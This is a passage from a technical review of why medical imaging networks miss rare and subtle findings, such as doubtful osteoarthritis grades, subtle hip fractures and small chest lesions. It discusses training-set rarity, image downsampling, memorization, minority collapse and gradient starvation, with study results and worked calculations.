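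In contrast, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of a deep learning model for automatic severity grading*, kept the uneven mix of grades they found in two Chinese hospitals. Of their 20,745 hips, 29% were grade 1 (doubtful) and only 1.6% were grade 4 (severe). They trained the network on roughly 4,850 doubtful hips and 260 severe ones, yet its sensitivity was 80% for doubtful hips and 97% for severe ones.

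Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Cross‐Institutional Five‐Class Kellgren–Lawrence Grading of Knee Osteoarthritis via Multitask Deep Learning*, used 8,260 knee images from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American research collection. They kept both knees of each patient in the same part of the data. Many earlier studies did not, so their networks could be tested on one knee of a patient after training on the other, which can inflate the results.

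The table gives the sensitivity for each grade, with the grade's share of the data in brackets.

| Study | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, knee | 80.7% (20%) | 53.7% (20%) | 72.7% (20%) | 75.3% (20%) | 82.7% (20%) |
| Xu and colleagues, hip | 95.7% (55%) | 80.5% (29%) | 93.0% (12%) | 90.9% (2%) | 97.0% (2%) |
| Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, knee | 79.5% (39%) | 61.6% (18%) | 59.0% (26%) | 89.6% (13%) | 89.2% (3%) |

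Severe disease was the rarest grade in both of the uneven datasets, yet both networks detected it well. They performed worst on grade 1 or grade 2, which had many more examples. An older system had the same weakness, with a sensitivity of 0.43 for grade 1 and 0.96 for grade 4 (Lee, 2024, *Accurate, automated classification of radiographic knee osteoarthritis severity*).

Part of this pattern comes from the grading scale. A network can mistake a grade 1 joint for grade 0 or grade 2, while a grade 4 joint has only one neighbouring grade, so all the middle grades are at a disadvantage. The scale does not explain why networks did worse on grade 1 than on grade 3 in all three studies, since both grades have two neighbours.

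The results also don't show that rarity is harmless. Xu and colleagues report weighting the training penalty to compensate for the uneven number of hips in each grade, which may have helped the network grade the rare severe hips correctly. Their test set also had only about 65 severe hips, although the network did equally well on the 44 from a third hospital. The safest conclusion is that a network can learn obvious signs from a few hundred examples but may fail to learn faint ones even from several thousand.

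### Mild disease on the wrong side of the line

A yes-or-no diagnosis usually depends on the boundary between grades 1 and 2, where doubtful disease becomes definite. Networks appear to perform much better by this standard. Alkhatatbeh and colleagues report an AUC of 0.981 for separating grades 2 to 4 from grades 0 and 1. *Kellgren-Lawrence grading of knee osteoarthritis using deep learning* (Vaattovaara, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) tested a network on 208 knees from outside the network's training data. Sensitivity for individual grades ranged from 0.372 to 1.000, but balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 0.902 for separating grades 2 to 4 from grades 0 and 1.

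As in the hip studies, a network can have a high AUC and still miss many cases in one subclass. The results published by Alkhatatbeh and colleagues allow a rough estimate of these misses. Only 38.9% of the knees that their network placed in grade 1 belonged there. It placed 138 knees in this grade correctly, so it must have placed about 217 there by mistake. At most 100 of those were normal, because the network misgraded only 100 normal knees. At least 117 therefore had definite osteoarthritis, and nearly all of these must have been grade 2, because 97% of the network's errors were by a single grade.

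The test set contained 327 knees with mild (grade 2) disease, and the network graded about a third of them as doubtful. (The published sensitivities imply an overall accuracy of 72.5%, slightly higher than the 70.3% the paper reports, so this fraction is approximate.) A clinic that used these grades to decide who has osteoarthritis would miss those patients.

### Disagreement among human readers

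People also have trouble grading these joints. Alkhatatbeh and colleagues also collected 3,162 knee radiographs from a Chinese hospital, and two of their eight readers graded each one independently. The two readers gave the same grade to 2,295 radiographs, or 73%. In earlier studies that the paper cites, agreement between readers ranged from 0.56 to 0.80. When the same reader graded the same radiographs twice, agreement ranged from 0.26 to 0.88, so some readers were very inconsistent.

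Xu and colleagues asked six orthopedic surgeons to grade 1,928 hips from the third hospital and compared their answers with an expert consensus. The two most junior surgeons matched the consensus on 71% and 75% of hips, the two most senior on 84% and 85%, and the network on 87%. Most disagreements among the surgeons, and most of the network's errors, were between neighbouring grades.

The comparison somewhat favours the network because the same small group of experts graded both the training and test radiographs. The network could learn how those experts grade borderline cases, while the six surgeons had to rely on their own judgement. The network did worse on a different dataset of 1,249 hips from the Osteoarthritis Initiative. Its sensitivity for grade 1 fell from 80% to 69%, and only 62% of the hips it called grade 1 had that grade. Xu and colleagues suggest that different imaging methods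 or poorer images may be responsible.

In the study by Vaattovaara and colleagues, the network's agreement with individual readers, measured by quadratic kappa, was 0.74 for a radiology resident, 0.76 for a specialist trainee, 0.80 for a senior radiologist and 0.82 for an orthopedic surgeon. Quadratic kappa penalizes a two-grade error four times as heavily as a one-grade error. The values show that the network and the readers rarely differed by much, but the measure gives little weight to one-grade errors, such as grading mild disease as doubtful.

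Disagreement between human readers limits how accurate a network can appear. If two competent readers give the same grade to only 73% of films, a network that copied one of them perfectly would score only 73% against the other. The accuracies of 70% and 73% in the two knee studies are therefore not as poor as they look, although the mix of knees differs between datasets. They also do not mean that the networks missed 30% of disease.

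Disagreement between graders also means that graded datasets do not fully separate faint signs from bad labels. Graders assess wear deliberately, so they don't omit it as unimportant, but their labels are still doubtful when the signs are. *Hybrid Ensemble Model for Knee Osteoarthritis Grading* lists this ambiguity at grade 1 among the obstacles to clinical use.

One result from Alkhatatbeh and colleagues may show how much disagreement between readers matters. They discarded every Chinese film on which the two readers disagreed, then tested the network on a sample of the rest without retraining it. Overall accuracy fell from 70% to 66%, as often happens at a new hospital, but the F1 score for grade 1 rose from 0.47 to 0.58. This score combines sensitivity with the share of grade 1 calls that are correct. Removing the disputed films may have helped, but grade 1 was also more common in the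 Chinese sample, which by itself tends to raise the F1 score. After further training on films from the same hospital, the F1 score reached 0.72.

Radiographs do not show cartilage directly, so readers could agree perfectly and still miss the disease. *Standard knee radiographs enable deep learning inference*, published in June 2026, examined 2,561 knees with a Kellgren-Lawrence grade of 0 or 1 and MRI results. MRI showed cartilage damage in 31% of them. A network trained on the MRI results detected this damage from the radiographs with an AUC of 0.73, so the radiographs did contain some trace of it, although part of that signal may only be the difference between grades 0 and 1. A network trained only on Kellgren-Lawrence grades is not trained to detect this damage, because its labels place these knees in the same two grades as healthy ones.

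## How does rarity in the training set lower sensitivity?

When rarity lowers sensitivity, it is probably because a rare subclass adds little to the average penalty, and so has little influence on training, and because its few examples may not cover the forms it takes in later patients. Rarity is not always harmful, since networks graded severe arthritis well after training on only a few hundred examples.

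### A small share of the penalty

For the images labelled "fracture", the average penalty that training reduces is

L = Σ pₖ Lₖ

where *p*ₖ is the subclass prevalence in the training set and *L*ₖ is the average penalty on subclass *k*. Each update moves the network's adjustable values in the direction that reduces the total penalty fastest, and a subclass affects that direction in proportion to its share.

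Oakden-Rayner and colleagues counted fracture types among the 643 fractures they analysed, but not in the training set. If the Adelaide development set had the same mix, its 4,861 fractures included about 290 subtle and 220 subtrochanteric ones. Subtle fractures would then make up 0.6% of the 45,786 hip images. Networks usually learn from small random batches, and with 32 images per batch, about four in five batches would contain no subtle fracture.

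This disadvantage can shrink as training goes on. Suppose the network scores easy fractures at 0.99 and subtle ones at 0.5. The penalty is then 0.01 for each easy fracture and 0.69 for each subtle one, so the subtle fractures make up 6% of the class but account for about 80% of its remaining penalty. A network that trains for long enough can therefore start to learn them.

The disadvantage lasts if the rare fractures look like something common. Suppose that *a* fractures and *b* unbroken hips look identical to the network, so it has to give them all the same score *p*. Their total penalty is

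−a log p − b log(1 − p)

which is lowest when *p* = *a*/(*a* + *b*). With 290 fractures and 290 similar unbroken hips, the best score is 0.5. With only 100 such fractures and the same 290 hips, it is 0.26, and a cutoff of 0.5 would miss every one of them. The fractures look the same as before, and the low score is a correct estimate for that training set. Metalwork resembles nothing in a normal arm, so *b* is close to zero and the best score stays close to 1 however rare metalwork is. This may be why the MURA network detected it so well.

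### Too few examples to cover the variety

A subtle fracture can cross the bone at different levels and angles, in thin or dense bone, on a film of a well-positioned or a twisted hip. A few hundred examples leave many of these combinations out. *Representation Matters* (2021) models the resulting error on a group with power laws, in roughly this form:

error ≈ A · m^(−α) + B · n^(−β) + C

Here *m* is the number of training examples from the group and *n* is the number from all groups. The first term shrinks as the group gains examples. The second shrinks as the whole dataset grows, because the network can learn features from other groups' examples that also apply to this group. *C* is the error that would remain however much data was added. If α were 0.5, a group would need four times as many examples to halve the first term.

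*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) questions the common assumption that more examples from a group reliably improve a model's performance on it. It relates the benefit to how separable the groups are in the model's internal representation. If a network represents subtrochanteric fractures similarly to the plentiful pertrochanteric fractures just above them, training on the common type can help it detect the rare one. That would fit the Adelaide network's high sensitivity for subtrochanteric fractures, though 29 cases are too few to confirm this explanation.

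*Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026) tested the effect of training-set size by retraining a network on between 5% and 100% of its kidney scans, three times at each size. The AUC for deciding whether a kidney had a cyst rose from about 0.55 to 0.80. For the rarer solid lesions it reached only about 0.65, and when the network also had to locate each solid lesion, its performance stayed close to noise at every size. The paper attributes this to the shortage of solid lesions. That is plausible, but the experiment changed the number of all lesions together, so it does not show how well the network would detect solid lesions if they were as common as cysts.

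### An experiment with dolphins and mountains

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues made subclasses rare on purpose in CIFAR-100, a collection of 60,000 small everyday photographs in 20 classes, each with five equally common subclasses. They trained a network on the class labels alone, such as "marine mammals", without labels for the subclasses. They then picked two subclasses at random, dolphins and mountains, removed 75% of the training images of each and measured accuracy again.

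| | All images | After removing 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Their class, marine mammals | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Mountains | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Their class | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Accuracy on dolphins is the share of dolphin photographs that the network classified as marine mammals, so it is equivalent to sensitivity. CIFAR-100 normally has 500 training images per subclass, so about 125 dolphin images remained. Their share of the marine mammal class fell from 20% to 5.9%, the same as the share of subtle fractures in the Adelaide data.

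A class average can hide more of such a loss than these figures show, because dolphins still made up a fifth of the marine mammals in the test set. Their 14-point drop therefore lowered class accuracy by 2.8 points. Developers usually split one collection at random into training and test images, so a subclass that is rare in training is also rare in testing. If dolphins had made up 5.9% of the marine mammals in the test set, as they did in training, the same drop would have lowered class accuracy by only 0.8 points.

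With the usual 100 test images per subclass, the drop for mountains is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001), while the evidence for dolphins is weaker (p ≈ 0.03). The experiment covered only two subclasses of natural images, and the paper gives a single result for each condition, with no measure of how much accuracy varies when the same network is retrained. Removing dolphin images reduced both their number and their share of the penalty, so the result does not show which mattered.

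In a separate check on the full dataset, accuracy on the worst subclass was in some cases more than 30 points below that of its class. To test whether this was random variation, the team shuffled the subclass labels within each class and recalculated the accuracies. The variance between subclasses fell by 66% on average, so most of the original differences were real. Rarity cannot have caused them, because every subclass in the full dataset has the same number of images. The shuffling shows that some subclasses are harder than others, but the evidence about rarity comes only from the two subclasses from which the team removed images.

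### Why a network may have to memorize rare cases

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a mathematical reason why rare cases lead to errors. In this theory, each class is a long-tailed mixture of subpopulations, with a few common ones and a great many rare ones. A learner may be unable to classify a subpopulation correctly until it has trained on at least one example from that subpopulation.

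A dataset of *n* images will contain some subpopulations only once. If such a subpopulation has a frequency of around 1/*n*, memorizing the label of its one example will help with similar cases later. If it is far rarer than that, memorizing the label is practically useless. The two kinds cannot be distinguished from a single example, so a learning algorithm has to memorize both to achieve the lowest error. Feldman measures memorization of an example as the probability that the trained model labels it correctly, minus the same probability when the example is left out of training.

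The theory can also be used to estimate how much error results from failing to memorize. Feldman's example has 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, and the frequency of the *i*-th most common subpopulation is proportional to 1/*i*. About 17% of the training examples are then the only ones from their subpopulation. A learner that did not fit them would have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the lowest achievable rate, which is about 15% in a task with ten classes.

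In the hip data, a fracture pattern that accounts for one fracture in 5,000 would have a 38% chance of not appearing among the 4,861 training fractures. The theory probably fits such rare patterns, or the hips with Paget's disease in the Adelaide audit, better than it fits subtle fractures as a group. It assumes that subpopulations differ enough that the model needs examples of each, but many types of fracture share signs such as a broken cortex.

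Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the idea on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the images, and compared networks trained with and without a given image. About 32% of the training images had a memorization value of at least 0.3. Removing all of these lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for an equally large random set. Accuracy on 1,462 test images (2.9% of the total) depended strongly on particular training images, and for 1,298 of those test images it depended on just one. These effects support the theory but are modest.

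Methods that limit memorization, including some that protect privacy, can therefore reduce accuracy more for rare subgroups than for common ones. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory, arguing that memorized rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of features. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes further theoretical support but cautions that it is unclear how far these results apply to more typical datasets.

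### Minority collapse

A rare class can become harder to detect when it makes up a smaller share of the training data, even if its number of examples stays the same. In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues (2021) studied a network's last layer, which uses a separate set of weights to calculate each class's score. They trained networks on ten-class datasets in which some classes had *R* times as many images as the others. As *R* increased, the weights for the scarce classes became more alike, and beyond a certain ratio they were practically identical. A network in this state gives all the scarce classes the same probability, whatever the image shows.

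Fang and colleagues call this minority collapse. They proved that the weights converge in a simplified model as *R* grows without limit, and they observed the collapse in experiments on real networks at finite ratios. They explain that the common classes dominate the average loss, so training separates the weights of those classes from one another while the weights of the scarce classes merge.

In one experiment, the team kept each scarce class at five or six images and enlarged only the common classes. Accuracy on the scarce classes fell when the ratio between class sizes reached 1,000. The power-law formula above cannot account for this drop because it treats extra data from other groups as a benefit.

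Minority collapse, however, occurs only among labelled classes, and only when at least two of them are scarce. A yes-or-no fracture classifier has no separate weights for subtle and subtrochanteric fractures, so this kind of merging cannot occur. The result is more relevant to networks that name the type of fracture or choose among many diagnoses.

### Rare findings on chest radiographs

The largest medical comparisons come from chest radiographs, where datasets label dozens of findings that vary widely in frequency. These findings are labelled classes too, so the network gets feedback on each one during training, which it does not get for a hidden subclass.

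In the CXR-LT challenges (LT stands for "long-tailed"), research teams compete to detect common and rare findings in the same chest X-rays. The main measure is average precision. For each true case, the organizers calculate what share of the images ranked at least as high are true cases, then average these shares. In *CXR-LT 2024* (2025), the four best teams scored about 0.57 for findings present in more than 10% of the training images, 0.26 for those in 1% to 10%, and 0.13 for those in less than 1%.

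Average precision tends to fall as a finding becomes rarer in the test set, even when the model detects it equally well, so this steep decline does not necessarily mean that detection is worse. Similarly, a positive result is less trustworthy in a clinic where few patients have the disease.

*CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest challenge, which used 142,928 training images with labels from radiology reports and 1,400 test images with labels that radiologists had reviewed. The table gives average precision by how common the finding was.

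| Team | Over 10% | 1–10% | 0.1–1% | Under 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.734 | 0.484 | 0.468 | 0.826 |
| B | 0.736 | 0.489 | 0.455 | 0.328 |
| C | 0.695 | 0.424 | 0.435 | 0.381 |
| D | 0.690 | 0.429 | 0.359 | 0.347 |
| E | 0.661 | 0.384 | 0.368 | 0.258 |
| F | 0.568 | 0.281 | 0.157 | 0.038 |

The last column is too erratic to interpret. One of its findings, hydropneumothorax (air and fluid around the lung), seems to have appeared in a single test image. With one true case, average precision is 1 divided by that image's position in the ranking. Team A scored 1.000, team D 0.167 and team B 0.013, which correspond to positions 1, 6 and about 77.

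Dong and colleagues conclude that performance consistently decreases as findings become rarer. Scores clearly drop when a finding's frequency falls below 10%, but the scores of the three best teams barely change between the next two columns. Scores vary much more between individual findings. The published averages for the 0.1–1% column match a group of ten findings that includes central venous catheters, on which team A scored 0.93, and sternotomy (surgical opening of the breastbone, which leaves metal wires), on which it scored 0.90. The group also includes masses, on which team A scored only 0.13. Like the metalwork in MURA, catheters and wires are easy to detect although they are rare.

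The AUC allows a fairer comparison because it does not depend on how common a finding is in the test set. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) reports opposite trends in two datasets. In CheXpert, the AUC fell from 0.837 for the most common third of findings to 0.777 for the rarest third. In ChestX-ray14, it rose from 0.73–0.76 to 0.81–0.83, depending on the network. The most common finding in ChestX-ray14 is infiltration, a vague shadowing that is also the hardest to detect, while many of the rare findings are visually distinctive. Comparing common and rare findings therefore cannot isolate the effect of rarity, because the findings also differ in how easy they are to see.

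In the 2026 challenge, team A had a mean AUC of 0.926 across all 30 findings, but its mean sensitivity was only 30% at the organizers' fixed cutoff. Team C had a lower AUC (0.883) but a higher sensitivity (51%). By the *a*/(*a* + *b*) argument, uncommon findings should get low scores. Lowering the cutoff for each finding would catch some of the missed cases but cause more false alarms.

### Has large-scale pretraining narrowed the gap?

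Most current systems start from a network pretrained on a large collection of images, which developers then adapt to their task. Vision-language models learn from images paired with text, such as radiology reports, so they can learn something about findings that nobody has labelled. Pooling data from several hospitals may also help, because a finding can be rare in one collection and common in others. *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (2025) gives pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) as an example.

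Pretraining has so far shown little sign of closing the gap. Eight of the nine leading teams in the 2024 challenge used it, and their scores still fell from 0.57 to 0.13. On the 26 findings also covered by the 2023 challenge, the four best teams scored 0.370 to 0.373, compared with 0.349 to 0.372 a year earlier. The 2026 scores are higher, but the images, labels and findings were different.

In *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*, an early summary of the results, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2026) inferred from team A's success that it had used a vision-language model for both tasks. Their later, fuller description shows that team A used one only for findings without training labels. For the 30 labelled findings, it used an image network pretrained on chest radiographs and several methods for giving rare findings more weight. In the 0.1–1% group, team D scored 0.359 with a network pretrained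 on more than 700,000 chest radiographs, while team C scored 0.435 with one pretrained only on everyday photographs. The teams' systems differed in many other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining, but it shows that pretraining on a large medical collection did not guarantee better results on rare findings.

Pretraining has the clearest benefit for findings with no labelled examples. The 2026 challenge included six such findings, and the best team's network reached an AUC of 0.81 and an average precision of 0.43, compared with about 0.17 for guessing. At the fixed cutoff, however, it found only about 10% of the cases, because it usually ranked images with these findings above images without them but still scored most of them below the cutoff.

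Visibility also matters in pretrained models. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) lists the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure closely related to average precision, for several of them. The best model scored 82% for pneumothorax (2.6% prevalence) and 75% for atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue (14% prevalence), but only 24% for interstitial lung disease (2% prevalence).

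### When developers leave rare findings out

Some developers avoid the problem by excluding rare fracture types. Murphy, Ehrhardt and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning outperforms clinical experts in classification of hip fractures*, trained a network to sort hip radiographs into intracapsular fractures, trochanteric fractures and unbroken hips, with 92% accuracy. They had oversampled the less common fracture types but still had only 114 images of subtrochanteric fractures, compared with 1,089 of intracapsular and 993 of trochanteric fractures. They left the subtrochanteric fractures out for lack of data and listed this as a limitation. The 92% accuracy therefore doesn't cover patients with these fractures, and the network can't classify them correctly because it has no category for them.

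Researchers still leave out rare findings when they have much larger datasets. *Med-AR* (2026) trained a chest radiograph model only on findings with a prevalence above 0.0002. In its internal collection of about 1.4 million images, a finding at that limit would have about 280 examples, nearly as many as the estimated number of subtle fractures in the Adelaide data.

Images of an excluded finding can stay in the training set. In the 2026 chest challenge, a training image whose only abnormality was outside the 30 chosen categories stayed in the dataset, labeled negative for every category. Dong and colleagues warn that such images are not confirmed normal studies.

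## How does visual subtlety lower sensitivity?

A finding can be common in the training data and still go undetected because its signs are faint, as in early osteoarthritis. Shrinking the image may erase part of the sign, and training tends to favour more obvious signs. Doctors also overlook faint findings and label the images normal, which trains the network to overlook similar findings.

### What makes a finding subtle

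Size is the easiest property to measure, because a radiologist can draw a box around a finding and count the pixels inside. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (Muthyala, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports box sizes for 3,543 chest radiographs. The median box filled about 2% of the image for a mass, 0.19% for a nodule and 0.07% for a calcification.

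Contrast is the difference in brightness between a finding and its surroundings:

C = (I_f − I_b) / I_b

Here *I*_f is the average brightness of the finding and *I*_b that of the background. Dividing the difference between them by the normal variation in the background, instead of by *I*_b, gives the contrast-to-noise ratio. This ratio is often more informative, since a faint line is easier to see on an even background than among the fine struts inside a bone. A finding can also be large but low in contrast, as when a hairline fracture across the femoral neck needs a large bounding box but is barely visible.

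Some findings are hard to detect because they resemble something harmless. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (Nakamura, Wada and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 false alarms from a commercial product. Ten were skin folds, whose edges look like the thin line at the surface of a collapsed lung. A network that gives such lines low scores to avoid false alarms will probably give low scores to some real collapsed lungs too.

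Visibility can also depend on the view. Fluid around the lung (a pleural effusion) collects first in a deep recess at the back of the chest, which a side view shows better than a frontal one. *When the Diaphragm Deceives*, a 2026 case report, cites about 200 mL as the volume usually needed for fluid to be visible on a frontal film of an upright patient. Occasionally, 500 mL or more can be present without a clear sign on the frontal film.

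Researchers can capture all of these properties at once by measuring how often people find the abnormality. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists detected 82% of artificial nodules in a model chest at 10 mm, 66% at 8 mm and 14% at 5 mm. However, if a group of cases is defined by what people miss, any comparison with a network on that group will be biased against people.

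In the 2021 thesis, Oakden-Rayner wrote that researchers had hardly studied conspicuity. Most computer-vision benchmarks showed obvious objects that filled much of the picture, so their results might not apply to small and subtle medical findings. Researchers have studied conspicuity more since then, and several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare small and large findings. But nearly all of these studies grade findings by size and few by contrast, so they provide little evidence about long, faint signs such as hairline fractures.

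### What shrinking an image removes

Shrinking a radiograph reduces the contrast of thin fracture lines more than that of wide gaps. Suppose a fracture appears as a dark line two pixels wide on a film 2,000 pixels wide. If a developer shrinks the film to 512 pixels wide, each new pixel averages a block about 3.9 old pixels wide. When the line falls inside one column of blocks, it fills 2/3.9 of each block and keeps about 51% of its contrast. When it is split evenly between two columns, it keeps only about a quarter of its contrast in each. At 224 pixels, a traditional input size for image networks, the blocks are 8.9 pixels wide and the line keeps at most 22% of its contrast. A gap 20 pixels wide would keep its full contrast in at least one column at either size.

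Averaging also smooths out random grain, which partly makes up for the lost contrast. It does much less to remove larger structures such as ribs and skin folds, so a faint line may still be hard to tell from normal anatomy.

In *Higher Chest X-ray Resolution Improves Classification Performance* (2023), Wollek, Hyska and colleagues trained the same type of network at five resolutions on a public set of 112,120 chest radiographs. The table gives the AUC for three of the 14 findings and the mean AUC for all 14.

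| Image width in pixels | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule | 0.669 | 0.719 | 0.761 | 0.780 | 0.803 |
| Mass | 0.765 | 0.827 | 0.830 | 0.813 | 0.829 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.858 | 0.900 | 0.906 | 0.909 | 0.908 |
| Mean of 14 findings | 0.775 | 0.816 | 0.827 | 0.826 | 0.842 |

The AUC for an enlarged heart hardly changed above 128 pixels, while the AUC for nodules rose with each increase in resolution. The paper gives one result per resolution without error margins, and the dip for masses at 512 pixels suggests that differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may be due to chance. The rise for nodules was much larger, at 0.134.

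Wollek and colleagues also compared saliency maps with boxes that radiologists had drawn around 18 nodules. At 256 pixels, no highlighted area matched a nodule, although the AUC was 0.761. At 1,024 pixels, 61% of the nodules had a match. They concluded that a network trained on small images may have to rely on features that are only spuriously correlated with nodules. That is possible, but saliency maps from small images are also coarse, so a highlighted area can cover a nodule and still be too large to count as a match.

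More recent work confirms that higher resolution helps most with small findings, though going above 512 pixels adds little. Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025), in *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, used 816,183 radiographs from seven collections. Going from 224 to 512 pixels typically raised the mean AUC by one or two points out of 100. The gains were largest for small, localized findings and those that depend on seeing a boundary, while results for large structures changed little. Going from 512 to 1,024 pixels significantly improved results in only two of 15 comparisons, and nine showed no gain or a loss.

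Buyukdemirci and Saritas (2026), in *Impact of Input Resolution on Mammographic Mass Detection*, trained 18 detectors to find masses on mammograms at six resolutions, from 512 × 416 to 1,600 × 1,280 pixels. They prepared and evaluated each detector the same way at every resolution. They scored the detectors by mAP50, the average precision when a detection counts only if its box overlaps sufficiently with the radiologist's. The median score rose from 0.367 to 0.441 for the smallest third of masses, but by only 0.007 for medium masses and 0.032 for large ones. Small masses still had the lowest median at every resolution.

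These medians cover only 57 of the 108 combinations of detector and resolution, because Buyukdemirci and Saritas dropped those that scored below 0.60 on the test images. The first and last medians may therefore come from different sets of detectors. They also left mammograms without a mass out of the test, so the results cannot show whether higher resolution caused more false alarms in healthy breasts.

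More pixels can even make detection worse. *Effect of Input Resolution on Retinal Vessel Segmentation Performance* (2026) tested a network that traces thin blood vessels in photographs of the eye. In one collection, sensitivity for thin vessels rose from 0.58 to 0.65 when the researchers shrank the images from 3,504 to 876 pixels. In another, with images of 1,280 pixels, shrinking lowered it from 0.64 to 0.61. According to the paper, a network can take in only a limited area around each point, and in a very large image that area contains too little of the surrounding anatomy to interpret a thin line.

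Developers who know where to look can avoid this trade-off by cropping, as the Adelaide team did around the femoral neck. According to *Seeing What Matters* (2026), most programs that write chest X-ray reports still shrink the whole film heavily, for example to 256 × 256 pixels, because their image networks can pass on only a fixed amount of visual information. The paper's system first locates suspicious regions, then adds detail from them at up to 1,920 × 1,920 pixels. This made its reports more clinically accurate, but the system can add detail only where it has already found something suspicious.

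### How a whole-image summary loses small findings

Even if a small sign is still visible after the image is shrunk, the network can lose it later. Many current systems use a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches, computes a list of numbers for each patch and combines these lists into one summary of the whole image. If there are 256 patches and a lesion changes only one of them, a plain average reduces its effect to 1/256. Most transformers combine the patches more flexibly, but a summary trained to capture the whole picture may still leave out a small lesion.

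Muthyala and colleagues tested whether five pretrained transformers capture subtle changes in an image. Two of them, BiomedCLIP and MedSigLIP, came from vision-language models. The researchers altered half of the images in three large chest X-ray collections, adding marks such as tiny dots or blurred squares a few pixels wide. They then trained a simple classifier to recognize the altered images from the transformers' numerical summaries of each image. It did little better than guessing, with AUCs between 0.500 and 0.524. Classifiers using the same summaries detected conditions such as an enlarged heart with AUCs of up to 0.913.

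When the classifier used only the patches that contained the alteration, its AUC was close to 1. The information was therefore still present after the image was shrunk and through most of the network's processing, and was lost only in the final summary.

Real lesions showed a similar but weaker effect. Within a single type of finding, the AUC was up to 0.243 lower for small lesions than for large ones. When the classifier received only patches from the lesion's location, the AUC was at least 0.899 for every model and type of finding. This result overstates what a hospital could achieve, because the researchers supplied the location, and locating a small lesion is often the hardest part of detecting it.

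The experiment also kept the pretrained networks fixed, although further training on a specific task can change what the summary retains. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found that fully retrained networks with fewer than 90 million parameters outperformed a fixed one with 7 billion. Pretraining resolution may also matter. *Chest X-ray Foundation Model with Global and Local Representations Integration* (2025) reports that pretraining at 512 pixels instead of 224 raised the AUC by 3.3% to 3.7% on three collections and by 35.8% on JSRT, a small collection of films made for lung nodule research.

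### Why training favours obvious signs

A network trained on perfect images could still neglect a faint sign because of the way the penalty works. Let *f* be the network's raw score for an image before conversion to a probability, and let *y* be +1 for a fracture and −1 for an unbroken hip. The logistic loss, which is the penalty used for MURA without its weights, is

L = log(1 + exp(−y f))

Training changes the network in proportion to the slope of this loss:

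dL/df = −y / (1 + exp(y f))

The size of the slope equals 1 minus the probability the network gives to the correct label. When the network is undecided about an image (*f* = 0), the slope is 0.5. Once the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the slope is 0.01, and the image has one-fiftieth of its earlier influence.

Displaced fractures often show both an obvious step in the cortex and a faint line across the bone, while subtle fractures show only the line. An estimated 290 of the 4,861 fractures in the Adelaide data are subtle. Each fracture starts with a slope of about 0.5, so if all 4,861 show the line, their total push towards learning it is about 2,430. The network learns the step first because it is easier. If this lowers the slope of each of the 4,571 displaced fractures to 0.01, they contribute only 46, while the subtle ones still contribute 145. The total push towards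 learning the line is then 191, a fall of 92%.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation", after the gradient, the set of slopes that guides training. The paper examined how frequent features slow the learning of infrequent ones, so the idea applies to rarity as well as subtlety.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a formal definition. Let *s*₁ be the strength of one feature in the training data, and *z*₂* the trained network's response to another. The first feature starves the second if

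dz₂* / d(s₁²) < 0

When two features are linked in the training examples and one is stronger, strengthening it further makes the trained network less responsive to the other. The paper proves this for a simplified, very wide network that behaves almost linearly, but experiments on ordinary networks showed similar behaviour. The paper also notes that ignoring weaker features can prevent overfitting if the dominant feature remains reliable in new data.

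Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) demonstrated an extreme form of this preference in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They made images by placing a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. One class always paired a 0 with a car, and the other always paired a 1 with a truck. Four standard networks, including a DenseNet, reached 100% accuracy using the digit alone. Swapping the vehicles at random did not affect their answers, even though a network trained only on the vehicles could tell them apart with 95.4% accuracy.

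In another experiment, with artificial data, the simple feature could give the right answer only 95% of the time, while several complicated ones could always give it. The networks still used the simple feature and scored about 95%. With that feature removed, they learned the others and reached 100%.

These results come from constructed data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier work relied on such data because it lacked a general definition of a "feature". Radiographs also differ from the digit-and-vehicle images because a subtle fracture has no cortical step, so training keeps penalizing a network that relies only on steps. Gradient starvation should therefore delay the learning of faint signs but not necessarily prevent it.

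Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, tested a situation closer to this one. They built tasks from everyday photographs, with equal numbers of images in an easy group and a hard group, and compared training on each group separately with training on both together. For a ResNet-18 network, joint training made the accuracy gap between the groups 1.19 times as large on average (±0.12), so a 10-point gap would become about 12 points. The effect was strongest early in training and nearly vanished in wider networks. In an older, simpler network, joint training narrowed the gap.

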